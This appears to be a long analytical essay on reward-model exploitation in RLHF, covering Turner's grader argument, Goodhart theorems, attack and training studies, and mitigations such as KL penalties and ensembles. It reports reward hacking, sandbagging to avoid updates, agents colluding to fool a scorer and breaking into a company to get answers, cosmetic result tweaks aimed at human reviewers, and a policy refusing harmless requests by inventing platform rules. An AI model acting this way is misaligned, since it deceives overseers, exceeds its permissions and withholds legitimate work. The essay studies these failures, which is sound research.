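Alex Turner rejects the goal of building a reward model that no policy can fool, though developers would seem to need one if policies search for its errors. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". There and in other essays, he blames the conflict between policy and reward model on a particular design.

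In that design, an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them, and the developers try to make the actor care only about getting high ratings. Turner's example is an AI that should make diamonds, where the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the developers succeed completely, the actor cares about the estimates and only incidentally about diamonds. It then prefers a plan that tricks the grader into an enormous estimate to any plan for making real diamonds. The intended motive therefore leads the actor to look for adversarial inputs.

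Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. One version of the child cares about working hard, while the other cares only about how highly his mother would rate his plans, which he predicts using a mental model of her. Both versions behave well as long as she is smarter than the child. Later, the second version notices that plans get higher ratings from his model of her if they involve time near the gym teacher, on whom she has a crush, so he works a little less and spends more time at the gym. As he grows more capable, he finds larger errors in the ratings. The first version can also make mistakes about what hard work requires, but he has no reason to look for plans that would mislead him.

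The argument relies on the optimizer's curse, the same tendency to pick overrated options that affects programs in Maxwell's game. Suppose one plan in a million has a flaw that earns it the top rating. Someone who considers five random plans has a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding one, but considering ten million makes it almost certain. An actor that deliberately looks for the flaw may need far fewer tries. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they will fail even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

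The objection is about how a finished agent makes decisions, which Turner separates from training with a reward. Suppose people give an agent a reward of 1 whenever it touches a diamond. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to the touch. The resulting agent might value diamonds, shiny objects, or the reward itself, and the training procedure alone doesn't determine which. A reward model can therefore shape a policy without becoming the thing the policy cares about. Turner recommends using rewards this way, so that the agent comes to value diamonds directly.

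### Where the critics disagree

Several commenters replied that an agent with direct goals has the same problem in a less visible form, as a conflict between the AI and the people who trained it instead of between actor and grader. Suppose an AI that values diamonds discovers a cheaper process that leaves some impurities in the stones. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and the efficiency of the new process pushes it toward a generous answer. If its idea of a diamond differs from the developers', they will see an exploit where the AI sees a clever way to make more diamonds.

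Turner answered that the two agents still look for different things. An agent that values diamonds wants to avoid mistakes about them, whereas one that values ratings wants plans that the grader overrates. A commenter objected that what counts as a mistake depends on the standard used. By its own standard, the rating-seeker makes no mistake when it fools the grader, and it might carefully protect its ratings from real corruption. Both points have merit, since direct goals do not guarantee that the AI's concepts match the developers', but they remove one strong reason to search for cases where the concepts differ.

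A more practical reply is that training an agent to value diamonds requires rewarding the right behavior. If the agent holds a picture of a diamond in front of its camera and the developers reward it by mistake, they teach it to value pictures. Turner accepts that rewards must be accurate in the situations that actually occur, at least until the agent is capable enough to steer its own training, but considers this a much weaker demand than accuracy on every plan an agent could imagine. Developers who correct a reward model as the policy changes are trying to meet the weaker demand, while the stronger one is close to what Jenner's planning agent would require.

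The same commenter also thought Turner had pictured an unnecessarily weak grader, one that has access only to the finished plan. A better grader would also have access to the reasoning behind it, and perhaps to the actor's whole training history, and would reject plans that make the actor smarter without also improving the grader. Turner doubts this is enough, because an actor that has information about how the grader works can target its weaknesses. Neither side had experiments that could settle the disagreement.

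Turner's argument is strong against building an agent whose goal is high ratings. It is less useful against exploits during RLHF, where the learning algorithm moves the policy toward high scores whatever the policy's goals are. The boat in Krakovna and Kumar's example can learn to circle for points without any beliefs or goals about its reward function. Developers who take Turner's advice still need a reward model that is accurate on the replies their policy writes, or training will instill something they did not intend.

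### Habits, plans and other goals

A policy that fools its reward model out of habit may write the same reply as one that planned to fool it. For example, a chatbot may add empty citations because training strengthened the habit, without the chatbot ever representing a score, or because it worked out that something rates its replies and that citations raise the rating. If the developers tell it that the rating now penalizes citations, a chatbot that was planning should stop adding them at once, while a habit should persist until further training removes it. This test can mislead, because an obedient chatbot acting from habit might also stop if it took the statement as an instruction.

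*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* makes a related distinction between "high-complexity" and "low-complexity" hacks. High-complexity hacks are idiosyncratic, like the precise sequences of moves that early agents found in Atari games, and resemble overfitting to the reward function. Low-complexity hacks are general strategies that carry over to new tasks, and the essay places the recent behavior of frontier models in this group. A model that finds out how success is measured and then satisfies the measure, as a general strategy, is much closer to having the metric as a goal than a model with a fixed preference for citations.

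How the score is used also matters. A system may exploit a scorer because the scorer supplies its training signal, but *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* names a second risk factor, situational awareness, which is the system's knowledge of its own circumstances as an AI model. Habits learned in training can explain why a policy exploits the scorer that trained it. They are a poorer explanation when the policy defeats a scorer that was never used to train it, although habits learned on similar scorers might carry over.

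None of these tests reveals a goal beyond the score. The most telling sign of one would be a policy giving up score to protect something else. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes such a case among the ways agents could manipulate their training, in which an agent strategically withholds capabilities to avoid unwanted updates. A policy whose only goal was its present score would have no reason to do this. The agenda calls for tests of such behavior but does not report how often it occurs.

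### From weak policies to agents that study their scorers

Gao and colleagues described adversarial Goodhart as a policy actively manipulating the proxy. They left it out of their 2022 analysis because they thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could. Their description doesn't mention a separate goal, so it would include a policy that manipulates the proxy only to get a higher score.

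Weakness is no longer a good reason to rule out the policy as an adversary. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), from an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of an earlier METR report, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. It also describes a case from one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes about its models. An agent that had reached a solution by cheating widened a confidence interval to make the result "look plausible" while reasoning about human review. The agent was considering how its work would look to a judge, although that judge was a person rather than a reward model.

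The most elaborate example is a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. The scorer was an automated program attached to a test, not a reward model learned from human judgements, so the incident shows nothing about the errors of learned reward models. But it does show that agents can research how to trick a scorer, the kind of planning that Gao and colleagues thought their policies were incapable of.

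The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites OpenAI's early report that the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal solutions to the benchmark. But METR concluded after its own investigation that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Acting on either motive would help the agents score higher. Judging the policy's goals would require evidence of what "motives" lay behind such incidents and how training had produced them, which METR had already urged companies to investigate.

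So far, the reports fit the Cobra effect better than a separate goal. METR said in its June report that it was not aware of any agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. A deceptively aligned policy would also try to avoid such actions while anyone was watching, which weakens this evidence. The details of the July incident also point to the incentive. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* notes that the agents' task appears to have been impossible, because files they needed were missing, and that they had no way to object. If so, cheating was the only way to earn the reward.

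The essay proposes a right of appeal for such cases. An agent that believes its task is impossible could submit evidence, such as proof that a file is missing, along with a probability $q$ that the appeal will succeed. A separate verifier would decide the appeal and pass difficult cases upward, ultimately to a person. The agent would lose $(1-q)^2$ if the appeal succeeded and $q^2$ if it failed. When the true chance of success is $p$, the expected loss is

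$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. An agent with a 20% chance expects to lose 0.16 if it is honest and 0.80 if it claims to be certain, so exaggeration doesn't pay. The essay would also penalize agents for failing to appeal when they should, since otherwise silence would be the safest choice.

The appeals verifier also assigns scores, so agents may learn to fool it too. But if a policy pursues only its score, developers can change its behavior by rewarding an honest report more than an exploit. A policy with another goal might still not report a flaw that served that goal, even if reporting it would earn a higher score.

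## What policies and direct searches actually find

An attacker can give a reward model any text, while a policy in training can exploit only the errors that its own replies trigger. Studies of attacks are a good guide to what goes wrong in RLHF if attackers and policies find the same kinds of exploit, but if attackers find only strings that no policy would write, the weakness may never affect training. To compare the exploits, we need to know how fluent each one is, how far it lies from the training data, whether finding it required the reward model's gradients, and whether it works beyond the case that produced it.

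### The cost of a rare reply

Best-of-n sampling produces little KL divergence from the initial policy, only about 10 nats for 60,000 draws, but it can select only replies that the initial policy already writes occasionally. Like the suffix of rare tokens, an exploit with probability $q = 10^{-100}$ under the initial policy will practically never appear among the draws. A policy that always writes this exploit has a KL divergence of $-\log q$, or about 230 nats, from the initial policy.

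A policy that writes the exploit only occasionally is much closer. If it does so a fraction $\alpha$ of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its divergence is almost exactly

$$\alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha$ at 1%, this is about 2.25 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-25 sampling. A small average divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that every reply is ordinary.

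However, an exploit that appears 1% of the time adds only 1% of its extra score to the average. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-25 raises the average by about 2 standard deviations. To raise it as much at the same divergence, the exploit would have to score about 200 standard deviations above an ordinary reply. Rare exploits are therefore worth reaching only if some of the reward model's errors are very large.

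### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when errors are large enough for this. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a reply from the initial policy scores above $t$. The scores are heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$.

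The proof constructs a policy directly. Take all the replies that score above a high threshold $t$, and scale up their probabilities together until they add up to $c/t$. Each of these replies scores more than $t$, so together they contribute more than $c$ to the average score. The divergence from the initial policy is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

As $t$ rises, the first factor shrinks and the logarithm grows. The tail determines whether their product rises or falls. The last three columns of this table give the divergence in nats for $c = 10$ and three tails.

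| Threshold $t$ | New share of replies above it | $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ | $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$ | $\bar F(t) = e^{-t^2/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

Only the first of these tails is heavy. With that tail, the KL divergence needed to add 10 points to the average shrinks toward zero as the exploits become rarer and more extreme. With the exponential tail it levels off at 10 nats, and with a tail like a normal distribution's it grows without bound.

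If the tail is heavy because of the error, nearly all of the extra score is error. The average score can then be arbitrarily high while the average true reward stays at the initial policy's level and the KL penalty barely increases. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

By contrast, if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without bound. In simulations of best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, the true reward of the selected draw kept rising when the errors were normal. With heavier-tailed errors (lognormal or Student's t), the true reward began to fall after about 100 to 1,000 draws in five of six combinations.

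The independence assumption matters as much as the tails. In a counterexample from the paper, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero except for middling replies, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet a score of 10 almost always belongs to a middling reply with a large error, because an error of that size is far more likely than a true reward of 10. However strict the selection becomes, the average true reward can't end up above 1. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but the selection favors the best of the middling replies, so the limit is 1.)

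These theorems show that certain policies exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it could, Kwa and colleagues used PPO with an automatically adjusted KL penalty to train a small policy on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The policy's replies filled up with "the", and its score passed a billion. Capping the rewards would have prevented this. Because the bonus was heavy-tailed by design, the experiment doesn't show how heavy the tails of real reward models are.

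### How extreme real errors are

Kwa and colleagues measured those tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts by a chat model, Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's for the chat model's texts. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous.

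Sampling reveals little about errors that occur once in a billion replies, so the researchers also used Starling's gradients to search for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens. The best string scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual output, and the chat model would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its other figures.) Best-of-n sampling would reach the same divergence with about 1.7 million draws.

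These findings are consistent with light-tailed errors. But such errors shouldn't cause overoptimization if they are independent of the true reward, and Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true reward, so that replies with large errors tend to have features people dislike, such as padding. On this explanation, a policy overoptimizes by writing many moderately overrated replies, without needing any wildly overrated ones. Kwa and colleagues also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested.

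### Gibberish that outscores good answers

A stronger search found much larger errors, though in other reward models. Zhang and colleagues obtained their high-scoring gibberish by training a language model with reinforcement learning. A fixed re-coding of the vocabulary turned everything the language model wrote into meaningless text before it reached the reward model. The search used only the reward model's scores, not its gradients, and ran without a KL penalty.

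The main target was a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Before training, only 1.1% of the re-coded replies outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After training, all 800 did, with an average score of 43.8 against GPT-5's 17.5. A second re-coding succeeded 97.6% of the time. Against another reward model, built on a different language model, the two re-codings succeeded 97.9% and 92.9% of the time.

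Zhang and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each target and each re-coding, and the attackers found different patterns. This suggests that high-scoring gibberish is plentiful, but it doesn't show whether gibberish that fools one reward model would fool another.

When Zhang and colleagues truncated one set of exploits to various lengths, the average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens. A search limited to 133 tokens, like the one on Starling, would have missed such an exploit, so finding nothing in a short search is weak evidence that a reward model's errors are small.

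A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ would probably keep an ordinary policy from reaching this gibberish. If the policy's usual replies score as well as GPT-5's, the gibberish gains about 26 points, enough to offset the penalty on about 260 nats of divergence, or 0.13 nats per token over 2,048 tokens. The exploits are very repetitive, which reduces their divergence because a language model assigns high probability to a fragment it has just seen several times. But a jumble of code and words from several languages is still unlikely to average as little as 0.13 nats per token.

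The result strongly supports Jenner's argument about absurd inputs, but it says much less about errors close to ordinary replies.

### Three levels of pressure on graders of mathematics

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the same family of reward models in several ways, so attacks and training can be compared directly. They used process reward models from two developers, Skywork and Qwen. These models score each step of a solution instead of the whole reply, and their scores run from 0 to 1.

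At the lowest level of pressure, nobody searched for anything. The researchers had GPT-4o edit thousands of worked solutions and compared the scores before and after. Rephrasing a solution, or making it wordier or terser, changed the average score by 0.04 or less. The reward models were much less reliable at noticing edits that damaged the reasoning:

| Edit | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
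|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with the wrong question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

(For solutions paired with the wrong question, the paper's text contradicts this table and describes Skywork as the model that detects the mismatch.) Adding an assumption leaves most of a solution unchanged, and the result is still fluent mathematics. Skywork's score changes only slightly when this happens, so the error occurs on text close to ordinary text, and it was found without optimization. It resembles the on-manifold errors that Stutz and colleagues found in images.

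Next, Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then tried the same tokens on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 competition.

| Reward model | 2025 score without added tokens | With 50 added tokens | With 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
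| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

A single set of tokens made the smallest model rate nearly any flawed solution as almost certain to succeed, including solutions not used in the search. The tokens were mostly formatting and connectives such as "therefore", and the scores stayed high after small changes to them. The search raised scores only slightly on the larger Skywork model and failed on Qwen's. These estimates are rough because there were only eight solutions on each side.

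Of the searches described here, this search comes closest to the adversarial view's main prediction, because the flawed solution stays intact and only the added tokens change its score. But the prediction is about small changes, and adding a hundred tokens is a much larger one.

At the third level, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems with a process reward model as the only reward. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each reply's score with those of other replies to the same prompt. With the small Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

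The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate, flawed solutions. The policy trained on Qwen's scores wrote the same fluent sentence every time, cheerfully promising to solve the problem step by step, and then stopped. Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, and a reply with no mathematics contains no wrong steps.

To find out how much of the first policy's gain came from style, the researchers rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. Much of the remaining 57% was probably reward for mathematics that only looked substantial, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

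The 43% figure also seems inconsistent with the first level, where rephrasing had little effect. That test used the larger Skywork model, while the policy was trained with the smaller one, which may explain part of the difference. But the adversarial view predicts such a gap. Training had pushed the policy's style in the direction that raised the score, and rephrasing undid some of that. Rephrasing an ordinary solution moves its style in no particular direction.

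### Answers that grew longer

The best-known exploit of RLHF is writing longer replies. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO and a KL penalty in three settings: general questions, with human preferences (WebGPT); technical questions, with preferences taken from upvotes (Stack); and conversations, with synthetic preferences (RLCD). Replies became longer in all three. To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted replies into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the score improved within each bin.

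| Setting | Average length in the training comparisons | Policy before PPO | Policy after PPO | Share of score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 169 tokens | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 236 tokens | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 45 tokens | 59 | 94 | 27% |

In WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer outputs. Length accounts for a smaller share of the gain in Stack, probably because its policy already wrote close to the maximum length and had little room to write more.

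These figures only partly fit the off-distribution view, although length is a standard example of it. In RLCD, the trained policy's replies were about twice as long as the average reply in the comparisons. In WebGPT they were 36% longer, and in Stack only 9% longer, so the reward models in those two cases had probably seen many replies of that length. The policies didn't need to go beyond the data there, because they could exploit a preference for length that the reward models had already learned and exaggerated. Longer replies won only slightly more often than shorter ones in the comparisons, but the correlation between score and length ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. Length is therefore close to what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful but non-robust feature.

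The longer answers may not have been worse. Simulated annotators (language models that imitate human judges) preferred the trained policies to the initial ones in 58% to 63% of comparisons. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only a target length, the resulting policies did about as well, at 56% to 64%. The simulated annotators may simply like long answers, but length alone can't explain the whole preference, because picking the longest of eight replies from the initial policy clearly helped only in Stack. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from reaching the target length by repeating itself, forcing it to add detail.

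Newer reward models may have less of this weakness. Adding or removing verbiage barely changed the scores from the process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, although the policies in that study exploited the models in other ways.

### Refusals that cite invented rules

Developers also train policies against judges, which are language models that read a reply and write out a grade. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning judges, which think through a reply in words before grading it, with judges that grade immediately. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge and graded replies from 0 to 9. The researchers used its grades to train smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold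 judge grade the policies' replies.

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the top grade of 9 from their own judge while their grades from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. For policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's grades kept rising too, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

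The researchers then read the outputs and found that a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse harmless requests. When asked for an essay about good habits, it claimed that a platform policy forbade essays, faked the end of its reply, praised the refusal as correct, and quoted an invented rule that matched the request exactly. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. The gold judge's written reasoning treated the invented rule as real and concluded that the refusal deserved a high grade. The judge's instructions already included a warning about manipulative replies, and several attempts to strengthen those instructions failed.

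This is a serious problem for experiments that use a gold reward. Liu and colleagues describe reasoning judges as more effective, meaning that they lead to higher grades from the gold judge. But for the policy whose outputs the paper describes, the higher grades reflect a weakness that the two judges share. Someone who looked only at the grades would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved overoptimization.

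The exploit also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. The same policy scored 89.6% in creative writing on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that has GPT-4.1 compare a model's replies with those of a baseline. OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. Another policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of replies, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It made up extra task requirements that its own reply met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The two other base policies in the main experiment did worse on the benchmark, so the outcome depended on the policy as well as the judge.

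These exploits transferred, unlike those of the non-reasoning judges, partly because the reasoning judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the grades alone, policies fooled only the judge they had trained against, and the gold judge marked them down. Yet the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge on held-out replies almost equally well under both kinds of training, at 85.1 and 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Two judges can thus grade ordinary replies almost equally well and still lead policies to quite different exploits. This counts against the hint in Gao and colleagues' data that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust.

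GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges, so copying can't explain why it was fooled. More likely, it was fooled because many language models tend to accept what a text says about itself. If so, the weakness comes from their general training, and training on ordinary comparisons of replies would do little to remove it. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which even a single punctuation mark fooled other judges.

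### How the search shapes the exploit

Side by side, the exploits differ most in fluency and in what researchers know about transfer.

| Exploit | Fluent? | Distance from the training data | Reward model's gradients needed? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Yes | Small in two of three settings, judging by length | No | Simulated annotators also preferred them |
| Elaborate, flawed mathematics | Yes | Not measured | No | To new problems |
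| Empty promise to solve the problem | Yes | Not measured, but unlike any full solution | No | Not tested on other reward models |
| Refusal with an invented rule | Yes | Not measured, probably large | No | To the gold judge and GPT-4.1 |
| Tokens added to a flawed solution | Partly | Solution intact, with up to 100 tokens added | Yes | To new problems, mainly on the smallest model |
| Searched strings on Starling | No | Extremely large | Yes | Not tested |
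| High-scoring gibberish | No | Extremely large | No | Not tested between reward models |

The exploits in the first four rows came from training a policy, and all are fluent. The last three came from attacks, and none is fully fluent. Access to gradients doesn't explain the difference, because producing the gibberish didn't require it.

The starting point of the search explains it better. The attack by Zhang and colleagues and the training runs by Liu and colleagues followed almost the same procedure. Both used GRPO without a KL penalty, with the same learning rate and eight replies per prompt, and both obtained some of their strongest results with a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Yet the attack produced gibberish, while the training runs produced plausible refusals. They had different targets, but they also started from different text. Re-coding had made the attacker's replies meaningless before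 training began, while the other policy started with ordinary chat replies. Reinforcement learning reinforces what a policy already writes occasionally, so a policy that starts with fluent text tends to find fluent exploits first.

Results also depend on what a search is allowed to change. On Qwen's process reward model, the gradient search could only add tokens to a solution, so the wrong steps remained, and the lowest-scoring step determined the grade. The policy could omit the solution, and it found an exploit within 100 steps. Judged by the gradient search alone, this reward model would have seemed the most robust of the three.

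## How well remedies for distribution shift work

Researchers have tried all three remedies that follow from the off-distribution view: staying near the data, measuring uncertainty and collecting new judgements. Each one helps, but some exploits still work. Those exploits are the most informative part of the results, because distribution shift explains them least well.

### KL penalties and early stopping

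Gao and colleagues trained policies against a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters, using KL penalties of different strengths. Policies with stronger penalties settled closer to their starting point, but their gold scores there were about the same as an unpenalized policy's when it reached the same KL divergence. The penalty therefore did no more than stopping early would have done. At any given divergence, the penalized policies also had higher proxy scores without a measurable gain in gold score, so the extra proxy score was error.

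The off-distribution view predicts a gold score that depends only on distance. But Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, which complicates this account. They could not explain the difference, and they warn that their result on penalties may be sensitive to training settings.

### Penalties that grow faster for rare replies

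Let $w$ again be the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one. KL divergence is the average of $\log w$ over the new policy's replies, and chi-squared divergence is the average of $w - 1$ over the same replies. If a reply becomes a million times more probable, $\log w$ is about 14 and $w - 1$ is about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the KL penalty with $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which follows from their bound on the loss of true reward. The bound also suggests a value for $\lambda$, which shrinks as the correlation between proxy and true reward grows.

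Suppose an exploit has probability $q$ under the initial policy and scores $\Delta$ points more than every other reply, and that all the others score the same. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the exploit's relative weight by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so the exploit makes up half of its output once $\Delta$ reaches about $\beta \log(1/q)$. Under the chi-squared penalty, a policy that writes the exploit a fraction $a$ of the time gains $a\Delta$ and pays about $\lambda a/\sqrt{q}$. The exploit is worth writing only if $\Delta$ exceeds $\lambda/\sqrt{q}$. With both coefficients at 0.1, the thresholds are:

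| Exploit's probability under the initial policy | Points needed under the KL penalty | Points needed under the chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1.4 | 100 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 4.6 | $10^{9}$ |
| $10^{-100}$ | 23 | $10^{49}$ |

The chi-squared penalty rules out very rare exploits even if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. It does little to prevent exploits that the initial policy already writes often. It also penalizes a brilliant reply as much as gibberish if the initial policy is equally unlikely to write either.

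In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training without a penalty lowered the true reward. Training with the best coefficient for each penalty raised it from 16.37 to 16.81 with KL and to 16.94 with chi-squared. Chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27, though the chi-squared runs varied much less. Choosing the best coefficients also required the true reward, which developers don't have. The experiment used a reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, and the researchers found that enough optimization could exploit that model too.

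Penalties made a larger difference in tasks with many steps. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could choose doses only slightly smaller than the base policy's at every step, yet these differences added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the choice of dose therefore failed to improve on the base policy. Penalizing changes in the whole distribution of situations and doses recovered most of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that replies once, but they can differ greatly for an agent that acts over many steps.

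### Quantilization

A quantilizer limits optimization directly by ranking the initial policy's possible replies by score and drawing at random from the top fraction $f$ of their probability. If $f$ is 1%, no reply can become more than 100 times as probable as before, so the expected amount of any kind of harm is at most 100 times what the initial policy would cause, whatever errors the reward model makes. Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016. Laidlaw and colleagues mention them as an alternative to their own method but did not test them.

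The guarantee depends on exploits being rare enough. Suppose one in 10,000 of the initial policy's replies is an exploit, and these exploits outscore everything else. A quantilizer with $f$ at 1% would write an exploit 1% of the time. If the developers wanted more optimization and set $f$ to 0.01%, it would write only exploits. They couldn't choose $f$ well without knowing how common exploits are.

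Best-of-$n$ sampling provides indirect evidence about quantilizers, because it has a similar ceiling. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score still fell at high $n$, so their proxies must have overrated some replies that sampling could produce. A quantilizer with a very small $f$ would probably have selected those replies too.

### How DeepSeek-R1 used a learned reward

Developers can also limit how much of the training depends on a learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with rules that checked its final answers and their format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek trained the second, R1, in several stages. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning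 for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1's first stage of reinforcement learning also used only rule-based rewards, and DeepSeek added a learned preference reward only in the last stage, after the model's reasoning was well established.

In that last stage, R1's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The gain on Arena-Hard doesn't prove that the learned reward was safe to optimize, because the policy that invented rules reached a similar score on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts. But the order of the stages limits the damage a reward model can do, because R1 had no learned score to exploit during most of its reinforcement learning on reasoning.

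### Asking several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same reply. Their disagreement about an unfamiliar reply can serve as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, tested combining the scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. The next table applies these rules to three invented replies, and its last column subtracts half the variance.

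| Reply | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The mean favors the first exploit over the good answer, while the other two rules reject that exploit. None of the three rules rejects the second exploit.

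Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, from the same pretrained network. The models differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the layer that produces the score. In some runs, the researchers mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-$n$ sampling up to 12,500 draws, taking the minimum of the five scores or penalizing their variance prevented overoptimization, but taking their mean did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the policy's final gold score.

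A second 2023 study, *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, was less encouraging. It used comparisons labeled by people and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times on the comparisons for each task, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 replies, their top-scoring replies differed more than half the time.

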